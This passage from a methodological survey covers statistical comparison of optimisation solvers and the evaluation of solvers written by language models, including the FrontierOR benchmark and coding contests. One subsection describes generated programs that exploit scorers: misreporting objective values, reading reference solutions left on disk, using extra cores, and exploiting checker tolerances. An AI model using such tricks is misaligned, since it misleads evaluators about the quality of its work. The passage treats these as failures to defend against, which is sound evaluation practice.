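A deeper network may fit uniform maps too closely, or this training run may have happened to produce a network that is weak on clusters. The deeper network also did worse on clustered maps with 200, 500 and 1,000 cities, but those results can't rule out an unlucky training run because they all come from the same network. The main finding, that depth helps more than width on uniform maps, is safer because the gaps there fall along smooth curves as the networks get deeper, which would be unlikely if chance moved each gap by much.

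### The cost of retraining

The usual objection to repeated training is that it takes too much compute, and the objection has some merit. Luo and colleagues trained 12 networks, each on 60 million maps with two to eight GPUs. Using five seeds per network would require 60 training runs. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that five runs on the standard set of more than 50 Atari games take over 1,000 days of GPU time.

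Not every result needs repeating, though. Researchers can train the main network, and perhaps the ablation variant closest to it, with several seeds and run the other variants once. They can also measure the spread on a smaller version of the network. The smallest network in the study by Luo and colleagues has 1.3 million parameters, against 144 million for the largest, and five runs of it would show roughly how much the seed matters at that size. The spread may differ for larger networks, so a paper should say that this is an estimate, and the main result still needs repeating.

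Repeating only the last stage of training takes even less compute. The CLIVO researchers kept the data mixture their search had found and changed the seed of the final training. The resulting spread leaves out any random variation in the earlier search, so it is a lower estimate for the method as a whole.

Many seeds aren't necessary when the difference between solvers is large. The best learned solver in the survey by Ba and colleagues has an average TSP gap of 1.71%, compared with 0.03% for LKH-3, and it doesn't have to be trained five times to show that it is worse. Seeds matter when one solver leads by a few tenths of a percentage point, as is often the case between two learned solvers.

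Researchers can also avoid repeated training by publishing a trained network and claiming only that this network has a certain gap. Variation between training runs is then no longer a source of error, because users will download the same network. In the earlier example, this reduces the standard error from 0.40 to 0.03 points. The 0.40 figure applies again if the paper claims that the architecture or training method is better than another, or if a firm has to train its own version on its own deliveries.

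## Testing whether two solvers differ or are equal

Two solvers almost never have exactly the same average gap, so a table of averages nearly always has a winner. A significance test estimates how likely chance alone would be to produce a lead at least as large as the winner's. Claiming that two solvers are equally good requires a different test.

### Comparing solvers instance by instance

Both tests work best on paired data, where both solvers run on the same instances and each solver's result on an instance is its average gap over its runs. Ten runs on each of 100 instances give 100 pairs, not 1,000, because runs on the same instance aren't independent evidence about other instances.

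The table uses Vidal's results for eight of the 100 X instances, every twelfth one in order of size. The gaps are percentages, and the differences are percentage points calculated before rounding. A negative difference means the 2020 version of HGS found solutions with a shorter total distance.

| Instance | HGS 2012 | HGS 2020 | SISR | HGS 2020 minus HGS 2012 | HGS 2020 minus SISR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
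| X-n153-k22 | 0.016 | 0.024 | 0.041 | +0.007 | −0.017 |
| X-n209-k16 | 0.009 | 0.000 | 0.019 | −0.009 | −0.019 |
| X-n266-k58 | 0.224 | 0.115 | 0.174 | −0.109 | −0.059 |
| X-n322-k28 | 0.179 | 0.049 | 0.196 | −0.130 | −0.147 |
| X-n411-k19 | 0.060 | 0.042 | 0.328 | −0.018 | −0.286 |
| X-n536-k96 | 0.355 | 0.236 | 0.293 | −0.119 | −0.057 |
| X-n701-k44 | 0.653 | 0.384 | 0.160 | −0.269 | +0.224 |
| X-n916-k207 | 0.320 | 0.204 | 0.123 | −0.116 | +0.081 |
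| Average | 0.227 | 0.132 | 0.167 | −0.095 | −0.035 |

The gap of the 2012 version ranges from 0.009% to 0.653%, mostly because some instances are much harder than others. If we ignore the pairing, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is 0.090 percentage points, almost as large as the difference itself. The paired differences vary far less, and the standard error of their mean is 0.032 points. An unpaired comparison would need about eight times as many instances to get the same precision.

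The reason is that

variance of (A − B) = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B

The covariance is large when both solvers do poorly on the same instances, as the two versions of HGS do. SISR works differently and does poorly on different instances, so pairing it with HGS only reduces the standard error from 0.061 to 0.053.

Pairing training runs by seed number is less useful. A hard instance is hard for many solvers, but there is no reason to expect a seed that works well for one method to work well for another. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, paired runs this way to compare training methods for image classifiers. They found correlations of −0.23 and −0.44 between same-seed runs, neither distinguishable from zero with ten pairs.

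### The Wilcoxon signed-rank test

The null hypothesis of this test is that the solvers don't differ, so each paired difference is as likely to be positive as negative. The alternative is that the new solver finds solutions with lower objective values.

To compare the two versions of HGS, we rank the eight differences by size, ignoring their signs, from 1 for the smallest (0.007) to 8 for the largest (0.269). We then add up the ranks of the positive differences, where the new version did worse. Only X-n153-k22 has a positive difference, and its rank is 1, so the sum is 1.

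If the null hypothesis is true, all 2⁸ = 256 patterns of plus and minus signs are equally likely. Only two give a sum of 1 or less: the one with no positive differences, and the one where only the smallest difference is positive. The p-value is therefore 2/256, or 0.0078, so we reject the null hypothesis at the usual 5% threshold.

In the comparison with SISR, the positive differences have ranks 5 and 7, which add up to 12. Of the 256 patterns, 59 give a sum of 12 or less, so the p-value is 0.23. These eight instances don't show that HGS is better than SISR.

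Ranks stop one extreme result from dominating. On X-n308-k13, SISR has a gap of 1.63% and HGS a gap of 0.05%. This instance accounts for about a fifth of HGS's lead in the average gap over the whole X set, but in the test it only gets the highest rank. Similarly, an instance that one solver failed on gets the highest rank whether the penalty is 100% or 200%. Researchers usually drop instances where both solvers got the same result. The test assumes the differences are spread symmetrically around their centre.

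Ranking gaps is usually better than ranking raw costs, because with raw costs the instances with the highest total costs tend to get the highest ranks. In the SISR comparison, using raw costs would raise the sum from 12 to 15 and give a p-value of 0.37.

### Several comparisons at once

Accorsi and colleagues used Vidal's results for all 100 X instances to test HGS against SISR and OR-Tools. In standard form, the null hypothesis is that HGS and the other solver have the same average solution cost, and the alternative is that the HGS average is lower. (The paper reverses the alternative, but its conclusion that HGS is better matches the standard form.) The one-sided p-values are 0.000004 for SISR and 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ for OR-Tools. So HGS is better than SISR on the X set, although the eight-instance sample couldn't show it.

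Each extra comparison adds another chance of a false positive. If a solver is exactly as good as seven rivals and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% threshold is 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30%. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. Accorsi and colleagues divided their 0.025 threshold by two, and both p-values are far below the resulting 0.0125.

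The correction can change a close result. The p-value of 0.0078 for the two versions of HGS is below 0.05/2, but Vidal compared the new version with seven other solvers, and 0.05/7 is 0.0071. Separate tests on small and large instances should also count towards the number of tests if a win on either would be reported as a success. A claim that a solver beats every rival needs no correction, because all the tests have to succeed.

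### How large the difference is

A p-value doesn't measure the size of a difference. HGS beat OR-Tools on all 100 instances, and the usual approximation gives p = 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ for 100 wins out of 100. The p-value would have been the same if HGS had won each time by 0.01 points instead of about 4.

A 95% confidence interval estimates the size of the average difference between the solvers. The bootstrap from the previous section can produce one if it resamples instances rather than training runs and keeps both solvers' results for each instance together.

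On the eight instances, this method gives intervals of roughly −0.16 to −0.04 for the two versions of HGS and −0.13 to 0.06 for HGS against SISR. Eight instances are too few for this method. Colas and colleagues advise against it with fewer than 20 results, after finding that its false-positive rate in small samples was about 10% instead of 5%. A t-interval is safer for samples this small, and for the two versions of HGS it is a little wider, at −0.17 to −0.02.

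Resampling instances also treats the trained network as fixed, so it ignores variation between training runs. In simulations by Knopov and Shvai, nominal 95% intervals that ignored this variation contained the true difference between two training methods only about 53% of the time in the worst case.

Whether a difference between solvers matters depends on the application. HGS leads SISR by 0.08 percentage points on the X set, which would save a firm that drives a million kilometres a year about 800 km. Using HGS instead of OR-Tools would save 39,000 km. Both differences are statistically clear, but only the second would obviously justify changing software.

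Large generated test sets make this distinction more important. If the paired differences have a standard deviation of 0.15 points, 10,000 instances give a standard error of 0.0015. A lead of 0.01 points would then be highly significant, but would save the same firm only 100 km a year.

### Why "no significant difference" doesn't mean equal

The Wilcoxon test can't establish that two algorithms give equivalent results, although Accorsi and colleagues describe it as a way to do so. The test on the eight instances gave a p-value of 0.23 for HGS and SISR because there was too little data, as the test on all 100 showed. If a high p-value counted as proof of equality, the easiest way to show that a solver matches an expert one would be to run a small, noisy experiment.

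An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The researcher first fixes a margin δ, the largest difference that still counts as equal. The null hypothesis is now that the solvers differ by at least δ, and the researcher has to reject it. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, explains the standard method, called two one-sided tests. If d is the average difference and SE its standard error, the solvers count as equal when

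(d + δ)/SE > t and (d − δ)/SE < −t

where t is the value that a t-distributed variable exceeds 5% of the time. This amounts to checking that the 90% confidence interval for d lies entirely between −δ and δ. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each of the two tests allows a 5% error on its own side.

Suppose a learned solver's average gap is 0.05 points larger than an expert solver's, with a 90% interval of −0.08 to 0.18. If the equality margin is 0.2, the researcher can claim the solvers are equal, because the whole interval lies between −0.2 and 0.2. If the margin is 0.1, the researcher can't, because the true difference could plausibly be 0.15. The result doesn't show that the solvers differ either, because the interval contains zero.

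A difference test and an equivalence test can give four combinations of results, and each occurs among the eight X instances. The intervals here are t-intervals.

| Comparison | Significant difference? | 90% interval | Equal within 0.2? | Equal within 0.1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HGS 2020 and HGS 2012 | Yes | −0.16 to −0.04 | Yes | Not shown |
| HGS 2020 and SISR | No | −0.14 to 0.07 | Yes | Not shown |

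The results in the first row are consistent, because the new version of HGS is better than the old one by less than 0.2 points. If the differences are badly skewed, researchers can use Wilcoxon tests for both one-sided tests, as *Efficient Transformer-Inspired Variants of Physics-Informed Deep Operator Networks* (2025) does.

Claiming that a learned solver is at least as good as an expert solver requires only the second inequality, that the upper end of the interval is below δ. A learned solver that is much better still passes the test.

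When the claim is about a training method, the test needs one average difference per trained network, and it can take many networks. Knopov and Shvai re-examined a comparison of two training methods with two runs each. The methods' scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, differed by 0.0056, and the margin for equality was 0.01. The 90% interval for the difference was −0.032 to 0.043, which extends beyond that margin, so the test couldn't show equality. They estimate that two runs per method had about a 3% chance of showing it even if the methods were identical, and that an 80% chance would take 12 runs per method.

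If a small fraction of training runs fail completely, five runs per method will often include no failures. An equivalence test can then find two methods equal even though their true averages differ by more than the margin.

### Choosing the margin

The equivalence margin should be the smallest difference that would change someone's decision. Vidal considers LKH-3's 1% excess distance important because transport firms have tight profit margins, so an equivalence margin of 1 percentage point would be far too wide for vehicle routing.

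Even a margin of 0.2 percentage points is too wide for a claim to match the best CVRP heuristics. The average gaps of HGS, SISR, FILO and the 2012 version of HGS on the X set lie between 0.11% and 0.21%, so all four would count as equal under that margin. Yet Vidal considers the current HGS a major advance on the 2012 version, since it roughly halves the remaining gap.

The margin can also be based on how much the expert solver varies between runs. On the eight instances, an average run of HGS ended 0.07 points above the best of its ten runs. If the noise is normally distributed, the standard deviation is about 0.04 points per run. Anyone who runs HGS once already accepts that much random variation, so a margin of one or two standard deviations, or 0.04 to 0.09 points, would be reasonable. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026), which is about language models, similarly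 sets its margin at twice a tolerance measured in its own data. A weakness of this approach is that an erratic expert solver produces a wide margin and is therefore easier to match.

Lakens suggests that researchers with no practical basis for a margin use the smallest difference their sample could reliably detect. This is a poor choice for comparing solvers, because testing on fewer instances gives a wider margin.

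Researchers should fix the margin before seeing the results, whatever method they use. Otherwise, someone who has seen an interval of −0.08 to 0.18 can choose a margin of 0.2 and pass the test. *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* (2026) develops methods for margins chosen afterwards, replacing the p-value with a measure of evidence called an e-value. Knopov and Shvai recommend a simpler safeguard, which is to publish the interval next to the margin so that readers can apply their own margin.

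### Easy wins and small libraries

Suppose a new solver beats an expert solver by about 0.01 points on 70 easy instances and loses by about 0.5 points on 30 hard ones. It wins on 70% of the instances, but its average gap is 0.14 points worse. The Wilcoxon test shows no significant difference because the 30 losses have the highest ranks, and their sum, 2,565, is close to the 2,485 for the wins. All three results are correct, but the expert solver is the better choice for hard instances.

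The comparison of HGS and SISR shows a milder version of this pattern. HGS had the lower average cost on 79 of the 100 X instances, SISR on 19, and they tied on two. SISR does better on large instances, with the lower average cost on 13 of the 22 largest (X-n627-k43 and up). A Wilcoxon test on those 22 alone gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.04 in SISR's favour, but this evidence is weaker than it seems because the cut-off was chosen after seeing the results. Researchers should choose the size ranges beforehand and report the results for each.

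Splitting a library into size ranges can leave very few instances in each. With five instances, the paired differences between two solvers have only 32 possible sign patterns, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625. The survey by Ba and colleagues has five CVRP instances with 1,000 to under 10,000 customers, so no solver could reach the 5% threshold on them, however large its lead. More runs on the same five instances would make each average more precise but wouldn't add any pairs. The newer XL set has 100 instances in that range.

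### Performance profiles

A performance profile is a chart that compares solvers over a whole test set without reducing the results to an average. Dolan and Moré, in *Benchmarking Optimization Software with Performance Profiles*, defined it for running times. For each instance, divide every solver's time by the fastest solver's time. A solver's profile is the curve

ρ(τ) = share of instances that the solver finished within τ times the fastest time

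The height of a solver's performance profile at τ = 1 is the share of instances on which the solver was fastest. The height at which the curve levels off is the share it solved at all, so the profile accounts for failures without assigning them a penalty value. Changing the result on one of n instances moves the solver's curve by at most 1/n.

In Dolan and Moré's test on optimal control and parameter estimation problems, the solver LOQO was fastest on about 61% of the instances. LOQO and MINOS each solved about 70% within four times the fastest time. A third solver, SNOPT, had fewer wins than either but solved over 90% of the instances when given enough time, which a table of wins would not have shown.

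Ratios work less well for solution quality. The costs of good solvers are all within a few percent of each other, and a ratio of gaps is undefined when the best gap is zero. It is clearer to plot the share of instances on which each solver's gap is below a given level. For the eight X instances, the counts are:

| Gap of at most | HGS 2020 | SISR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 4 | 2 |
| 0.1% | 4 | 2 |
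| 0.2% | 5 | 6 |
| 0.3% | 7 | 7 |
| 0.4% | 8 | 8 |

The two curves cross, so neither solver is better at every level. HGS is more often almost optimal, while SISR is slightly more likely to stay within 0.2%.

In a profile of running-time ratios, each ratio depends on which solver was fastest, so including a third solver can change how two others compare. Suppose solver A takes 1 second on each of two instances, where B takes 3 and C takes 9. On a third instance, A and C take 4 seconds and B takes 10. In a profile of all three, C is within twice the fastest time on one instance and B on none, so C looks better than B. Without A, B is fastest on two of the three instances. A profile with several solvers shows which one is closest to the best, but it can't reliably rank the others, so a claim about two particular solvers needs a profile of just those two.

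## Evaluating solvers written by language models

Programs written by a language model run without the model or a GPU, so they are easier to time against an expert solver than a neural network is. Evaluating the search that produced a program is harder, because the search tries many candidates and keeps one.

### How the search works

Feng and colleagues ran three search methods, FunSearch, Self-Refine and ReEvo, on the eight FrontierCO problems. Each method starts with a prompt that describes the problem and gives starter code with the required input and output. For the TSP, the generated program receives a list of coordinates and must return a tour, then better ones until its time runs out.

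A script runs the program for up to 300 seconds on each development instance, all of which are separate from the test instances, and scores the results. The model then receives earlier programs with their scores and writes a new one. After 64 rounds, Feng and colleagues took the program with the best development score and ran it for up to an hour on each test instance.

The methods differ in what they show the model. Self-Refine shows it the best program so far and that program's results. FunSearch keeps ten separate groups of programs, called islands, and shows the model two earlier programs at a time. ReEvo keeps a population of ten programs and has the model reflect on why some did better than others. With 64 rounds and ten islands, each FunSearch island gets about six new programs, which is very few for an evolutionary method.

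The development runs also differed from the final test. The prompt asked for programs that would run for an hour, but the search scored them after five minutes. The CVRP development instances had 20, 100 or 500 customers, while the hard test instances have 3,000 to 30,000. The search would therefore not detect that a program runs out of memory on 30,000 customers.

### Uneven results

Over all sixteen test sets, the average primal gap was 13.3% for ReEvo, 15.1% for Self-Refine and 20.3% for FunSearch. The table shows the average gaps on the hard sets.

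| Problem | Expert solver | FunSearch | Self-Refine | ReEvo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSP | 2.89% | 35.82% | 32.00% | 37.77% |
| CVRP | 6.74% | 6.52% | 27.50% | 10.01% |
| Maximum independent set | 2.65% | 4.97% | 4.02% | 4.81% |
| Minimum dominating set | 0.63% | 95.21% | 5.71% | 5.81% |
| Facility location | 0.01% | 7.41% | 24.93% | 12.79% |
| p-median | 0.32% | 77.32% | 74.05% | 70.64% |
| Flexible job-shop | 0.01% | 12.10% | 1.14% | 2.16% |
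| Steiner tree | 0.50% | 5.82% | 6.93% | 10.03% |

FunSearch has the worst average on the hard sets, 30.7%, but 70% of that comes from two problems, dominating set and p-median. Without them, FunSearch has the best average, at 12.1%, compared with 12.9% for ReEvo and 16.1% for Self-Refine. A ranking that depends this much on the choice of problems is weak evidence that one method is better than another.

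The same method can also do well on one set and badly on another for the same problem. Self-Refine had the smallest gap of the three on the easy CVRP set (3.86%) and by far the largest on the hard one. Feng and colleagues suggest that language models have learned many heuristics but can't reliably predict which will work, so each search may end with a different strategy. Most of the programs used known techniques such as simulated annealing, which accepts some worse solutions early to escape local optima.

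These searches used o4-mini, an OpenAI model from early 2025, and much stronger models have appeared since.

### FrontierOR

*FrontierOR* (Kong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 180 tasks, each taken from an operations-research paper, and tests twelve models on it. Each model gets a plain-language description of the problem and the input and output formats, but not the mathematical formulation, the test data or the reference solver.

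The model writes one Python program, which may call Gurobi, and gets up to five attempts to fix crashes. If the program passes a check on a tiny instance, it runs on five large ones, with one CPU core and an hour for each. The reference is Gurobi solving a direct formulation of the problem under the same limits. The strictest measure counts an instance as a success only if the program's solution is feasible, at most 1% worse than Gurobi's and found at least as fast. The last column gives the same measure with the source paper's own algorithm as the reference.

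| Model | Feasible | At most 1% worse than Gurobi | Also at least as fast | Same, against the paper's algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 69% | 60% | 39% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58% | 44% | 30% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46% | 42% | 26% | 16% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 47% | 38% | 25% | 18% |
| Kimi K3 | 39% | 35% | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34% | 29% | 22% | 15% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 44% | 32% | 21% | 16% |
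| DeepSeek-R1 | 28% | 22% | 16% | 11% |
| GLM-5.2 | 30% | 22% | 14% | 11% |
| Grok-4.20 | 21% | 18% | 12% | 11% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Plus | 17% | 13% | 8% | 7% |
| LLaMA-4-Maverick | 9% | 8% | 4% | 5% |

The main obstacle is producing feasible solutions. The feasible solutions that programs returned were, on average, within about 5% of Gurobi's in quality for every model. Common errors included missing capacity constraints and output in the wrong format.

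A direct Gurobi formulation is often a weak baseline, as it is for vehicle routing, so the last column is closer to a comparison with experts. Kong and colleagues reimplemented the 180 published algorithms in Python. These versions met the strictest measure against Gurobi on 63% of the instances, compared with 39% for the best model. Some of the originals were written in faster languages, so the experts' real lead may be larger.

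The models were also at a disadvantage because they couldn't improve a program that ran but gave poor solutions. Kong and colleagues therefore tested three search systems on the 50 hardest tasks, with 20 candidate programs per task. The success rate rose from 51% for the starting programs to between 76% and 78%.

### One search is one draw

A program search depends on chance, as a training run does, so S in the variance formula for training seeds becomes the number of complete searches.

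*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) reports that when a step that had produced a breakthrough was replayed with the same prompt, the model almost never wrote the same program again. It typically recovered a substantial part of the improvement with a different program. *TurboEvolve* (2026), which introduces a faster search system, notes that this variation makes it expensive to verify that an improvement is reliable.

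The wording of the prompt matters too. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) ran an evolutionary system called ShinkaEvolve on a circle-packing problem. It reached the best published result in all three runs with expert hints in the prompt, but in one of three with minimal hints. If the prompts were equally good, four successes in six runs would still split this way 20% of the time, so confirming the difference would take more runs.

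Averages over many tasks are less affected by luck in the search. In the experiment by Kong and colleagues, each of the 50 tasks had its own search, so good and bad luck partly cancel out. For a claim about a single problem, luck does not average out in this way, so researchers should repeat the whole search, ideally five times, and report every final program's result.

### The winning program's development score

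The winning program's development score is too optimistic for the same reason a best-of-k result is. If 64 programs are equally good and their average development gaps vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, the winner's gap will look about 1.2 points smaller than it really is.

FrontierOR shows the size of the effect. Each search used one large instance for development and kept the other four for testing. The starting programs succeeded on 50% of the development instances and 51% of the test instances, so the two groups were about equally hard. After the search, the three systems scored 94% to 98% on the development instances and 76% to 78% on the test instances.

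The search made the test result worse on 7 to 10 of the 50 tasks, depending on the system. One cutting-pattern program passed its development instance but exceeded the one-hour limit on all four test instances. A berth-scheduling program cut its development gap from 9.5% to 2.5%, but its gap on three test instances rose above 1%. More development instances of varied sizes would have caught some of these failures.

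The remedy is to choose between the last few candidates on a third set of instances, under the final time limit, and to use the test set only once. *Automated Large-scale CVRP Solver Design via LLM-assisted Flexible MCTS* (2026) at least separates the instances used to discover programs from the CVRPLib instances used to test them, and gives all solvers 2.4 seconds per customer.

Researchers should also run the program they started from. *LLM-Driven Joint Evolution of Coupled Heuristics Components for Routing Optimization* (2026) reports average gaps on twelve CVRPLib instances. Guided local search, a classical heuristic, had a gap of 6.24%, compared with 9.45% for ReEvo and 3.60% for EoH, another evolutionary system. The paper's own method had a gap of 1.69%, which is still large for instances with at most 189 customers.

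### What the model already knows

A language model's training data probably includes the papers on HGS and LKH, and perhaps published solutions to library instances. A program that uses a known algorithm can still be a good solver, though it doesn't show that the model invented anything. If the program contains a stored tour, however, it isn't a solver. Evaluators can check for stored tours by reading the code and by shuffling the order of the cities in the instance file, which leaves the optimum unchanged but makes a memorised list of city numbers useless.

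Kong and colleagues tested whether the models could recall the source papers. They gave each model only a paper's title, asked it to describe the algorithm, and had a second model compare the answer with the paper. Claude Fable 5 gave accurate, specific details for 103 of the 180 papers, while no other model did so for more than 30. Without the tasks based on those 103 papers, Claude Fable 5's success rate on the strictest measure rose from 39% to 42%.

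So recall doesn't seem to explain its lead. The test isn't conclusive, because a problem's description could prompt a memory that its title doesn't. The remaining 77 tasks may also be easier or harder than the others.

New instances give better protection. *The FrontierOR Challenge* (Wang, Hajek and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition that will start in January 2027 and score programs on private instances. The final will also use problems from outside the published benchmark.

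### Programs that exploit the scorer

A search keeps any program that scores well, even one that does so by exploiting flaws in the evaluation. A program could report a lower objective value than its solution has, read reference solutions left on the disk, use extra processor cores, or overload every van by slightly less than the checker's tolerance. This can happen by accident, since the search also keeps bugs that raise the score.

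The basic defence against misreported objective values is to recompute them from the solution. In FrontierOR, a program by DeepSeek-R1 for a minimisation problem reported an objective of −9274.33, but the checker calculated −8385.74 because a missing penalty had let the program ignore part of the objective. Using the reported value would have made the solution look about 11% better than it was.

In the FrontierOR Challenge's main track, each program runs without network access, with fixed processor and memory limits, and can't modify its own folder. Teams see their scores on private instances but not the objective values, logs or running times, which could reveal the instances. Some information still leaks in the qualifying stage, because a team can submit once a day for a week and only its best submission counts. The published score is therefore a best-of-k result on the private instances.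 The final uses a separate private dataset.

Wang and colleagues also acknowledge a weakness in their formula, which divides the reference cost by the program's cost for minimisation problems with positive costs. If 900 of a reference cost of 1,000 is fixed, a program that costs 10% more on the remaining 100 still scores 0.99.

### The cost of a search

Running 64 rounds on 20 development instances, at 300 seconds per run, can take up to 107 hours of processor time. Five repetitions would take about 22 days on one core, though they can run in parallel. Researchers should report this time and the cost of the model calls as they would report a network's training time. As Feng and colleagues point out, the finished program takes little compute to run.

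Removing the evolution is also a useful ablation at the same budget. Gideoni and colleagues tried two simple alternatives. The first asks the model for many independent programs and keeps the best. The second shows the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran successfully. On nine mathematical problems with $20 each, the first matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four and the second on six. They ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem, so these counts are rough, but the results make it doubtful that the more complicated search was worthwhile.

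### New records

A new best known solution is easier to verify than a claim about average performance, because anyone can check the constraints and recompute the objective. But a record requires only one success, so it doesn't show how often the method succeeds or how much computation the failed attempts used.

Some of the clearest recent examples of solvers written by language models come from mathematical constructions. For the first autocorrelation inequality, where a smaller bound is better, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve had reached 1.505 by 2025. *AgentDiscover* (2026) reports a bound of 1.50274353, which ranked first on a public leaderboard on 3 October 2026.

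People still contribute a lot to such results. On another of these problems, AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods all improved the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When Gideoni and colleagues rewrote the problem so that programs could search a larger class of functions, all the methods they ran reached 0.3482.

### Human contestants

In AtCoder's heuristic contests, programmers have a fixed time to write the best program they can for a new optimisation problem. Within a year, AI systems went from narrowly losing these contests to winning easily. In the 2025 world final, the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak beat OpenAI's model by about 9.5%, according to Government Technology's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions?* (2025). An agent from the Japanese company Sakana AI later won a regular contest against 804 people, and its computing cost $1,300.

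In July 2026 an OpenAI system won the world final by a wide margin, although the organisers had chosen a problem meant to suit humans. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports Dębiak's guess that people would have needed at least a few more days to match its score. The contest had good safeguards for a fair comparison, since the problem was new and, according to AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026), the final ranking uses different inputs from the provisional one.

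The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) describes the winning system as a model comparable to GPT-5.6 with software that lets it use more computing power. GPT-5.6 Sol met the strictest measure in FrontierOR on only 22% of the instances with a single program. The two tests involve different problems, but much of the difference in results probably comes from the chance to test and revise.

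Comparisons with past contests are weaker, because the winning programs may be in the training data. Ranks can also exaggerate differences. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) lists the best human scores in the contest that Sakana AI won, and the first and fifth differ by less than 0.3%. Some contests score entries relative to each other, so an entry's score can change as others submit. AgentDiscover reports absolute scores for one such contest for this reason.

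*KAPSO* (2026) compares two agents on a benchmark of past AtCoder contests and reports similar total costs. One finished in the top 6.1% on average for $915, and the other in the top 6.8% for $1,003.

### Coding agents against mature solvers

Beating contestants who have hours or days is easier than beating a solver that specialists have improved for years. In *How Good Are Coding Agents at Automatic Algorithm Design?*, Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this with four coding agents, which can read, edit and run whole codebases, including OpenAI's Codex with GPT-6 Astra. They used the TSP, flow-shop scheduling (every job visits the machines in the same order) and three industrial problems from the ROADEF/EURO Challenge, an optimisation competition.

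The solvers the agents wrote from scratch beat the human-designed algorithms they were compared with on flow-shop scheduling, but were still far behind mature expert solvers on the TSP and two of the industrial problems. The agents did better when they started from an existing solver, and in several cases the improvements carried over to unseen instances.

For the TSP, the existing solver was EAX, the genetic heuristic that solved every small map in the experiment by Liu and colleagues. The agents improved it, but by no more than a simple parameter change would have. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* reports a similar result for mathematical problems, where tuning the numerical settings of a program from the middle of a search often matched or beat the final program. A paper that reports an improved expert solver should therefore include results for the original solver with its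 parameters tuned for the same amount of computing time.

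## What a results section should report

Several groups have set out rules for running and reporting solver comparisons. The rules overlap but differ on points that can change a ranking, and most are voluntary.

### Guidelines, benchmarks and competitions

Accorsi and colleagues published guidelines in 2022 for machine-learning researchers who want their experiments to convince routing specialists. They ask for standard public instances, the best available specialist solvers, running times on a single CPU thread, Wilcoxon tests and charts of the gap against time. For solvers that make random choices, they want averages over multiple runs, typically 10 or 50. They concede that this isn't enough for statistical significance, but it shows whether a solver's results are stable. They don't mention training the network more than once.

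These guidelines also cover competing solvers whose code isn't public. Researchers should treat the published results for such a solver as the ones its designers chose to be judged on, with a stopping point the designers also chose. Nobody enforces the guidelines, but reviewers can refer to them.

Each benchmark suite fixes a protocol in advance, but only for the people who run that benchmark. *RL4CO* (Berto, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a software library with 27 problems and 23 learning methods. It focuses on comparing learned solvers with one another and leaves fuller comparisons with expert solvers to later work. ML4CO-Bench-101 (Ma and colleagues) tests networks in two rounds. In the first, the networks build solutions greedily with no further processing. In the second, they use full search and post-processing and are compared with traditional solvers. FrontierCO fixes the hardware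 and the time limit.

Competition organisers have the most control because they run the programs themselves. In the 2022 routing competition described earlier, Kool and colleagues ran each finalist's code in an identical software container on 100 instances the teams had never had access to. They then published the instances, the settings, every finalist's solutions and a notebook that rebuilds the final table.

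### What journals and conferences require

INFORMS, a professional society for operations research, publishes several of the field's main journals. Its general policy, INFORMS's *Research Transparency & Reproducibility*, is mild: authors "may be expected" to provide code and configuration files. Individual journals go further:

| Journal | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Operations Research | All submitting authors make code and data available unless they obtain an exemption |
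| INFORMS Journal on Computing | Authors of mainly computational papers release their software before final acceptance |
| Management Science | Authors of accepted papers that test algorithms provide programs and data before production |
| INFORMS Journal on Data Science (IJDS) | Authors upload code and data at acceptance |

The rules come from the journals' pages, such as Management Science's *Code and Data Disclosure Policy* and IJDS's *Data and Code Disclosure Policy*. INFORMS Journal on Computing can make exceptions under its *Software Policy*, and it freezes the public repository together with the paper. Operations Research also asks for a guide explaining how to regenerate the tables and figures.

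Such rules seem to work. Fišar et al. (2023) had more than 700 reviewers try to reproduce nearly 500 articles from Management Science. Under the journal's 2019 disclosure policy, the reviewers could at least largely reproduce more than 95% of the articles, excluding those where they had problems accessing data, hardware or software. But these rules only cover whether other people can rerun an experiment, so a paper that compares a network only with a weak solver could satisfy all of them.

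The machine-learning conferences rely more on what authors declare. NeurIPS authors fill in the checklist described in the section on seeds, and they can answer "No" to the question about error bars if they give a reason. The FrontierCO paper, published at ICLR, ends with a three-sentence reproducibility statement on where to find the data details and the code.

### Where the standards disagree

Ma and colleagues start with greedy solutions because they think heuristics before and after the network should not make up for a weak model, but a greedy ranking doesn't predict the ranking with search. Berto and colleagues tested the same trained networks in several ways on CVRP instances with 50 customers. With one greedy solution per instance, POMO's gap was 3.99% and that of PolyNet, which is designed to produce varied solutions, was 4.24%. They then let each network start from every customer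 on several rotated or mirrored copies of the map and kept the best solution. PolyNet's gap fell to 0.36% and POMO's only to 1.11%, while the time for the test set rose from at most two seconds to about two minutes.

Papers should therefore report both, and use the full method in any comparison with an expert solver.

Papers also differ on the hardware they use for timing. Accorsi and colleagues want single-thread times, while Feng and colleagues give the neural solvers a GPU. Berto and colleagues consider per-instance times more realistic than batch times, but they use batch times in most of their experiments. A paper can satisfy all three groups by reporting the time per instance on the hardware it used and an estimated single-thread time.

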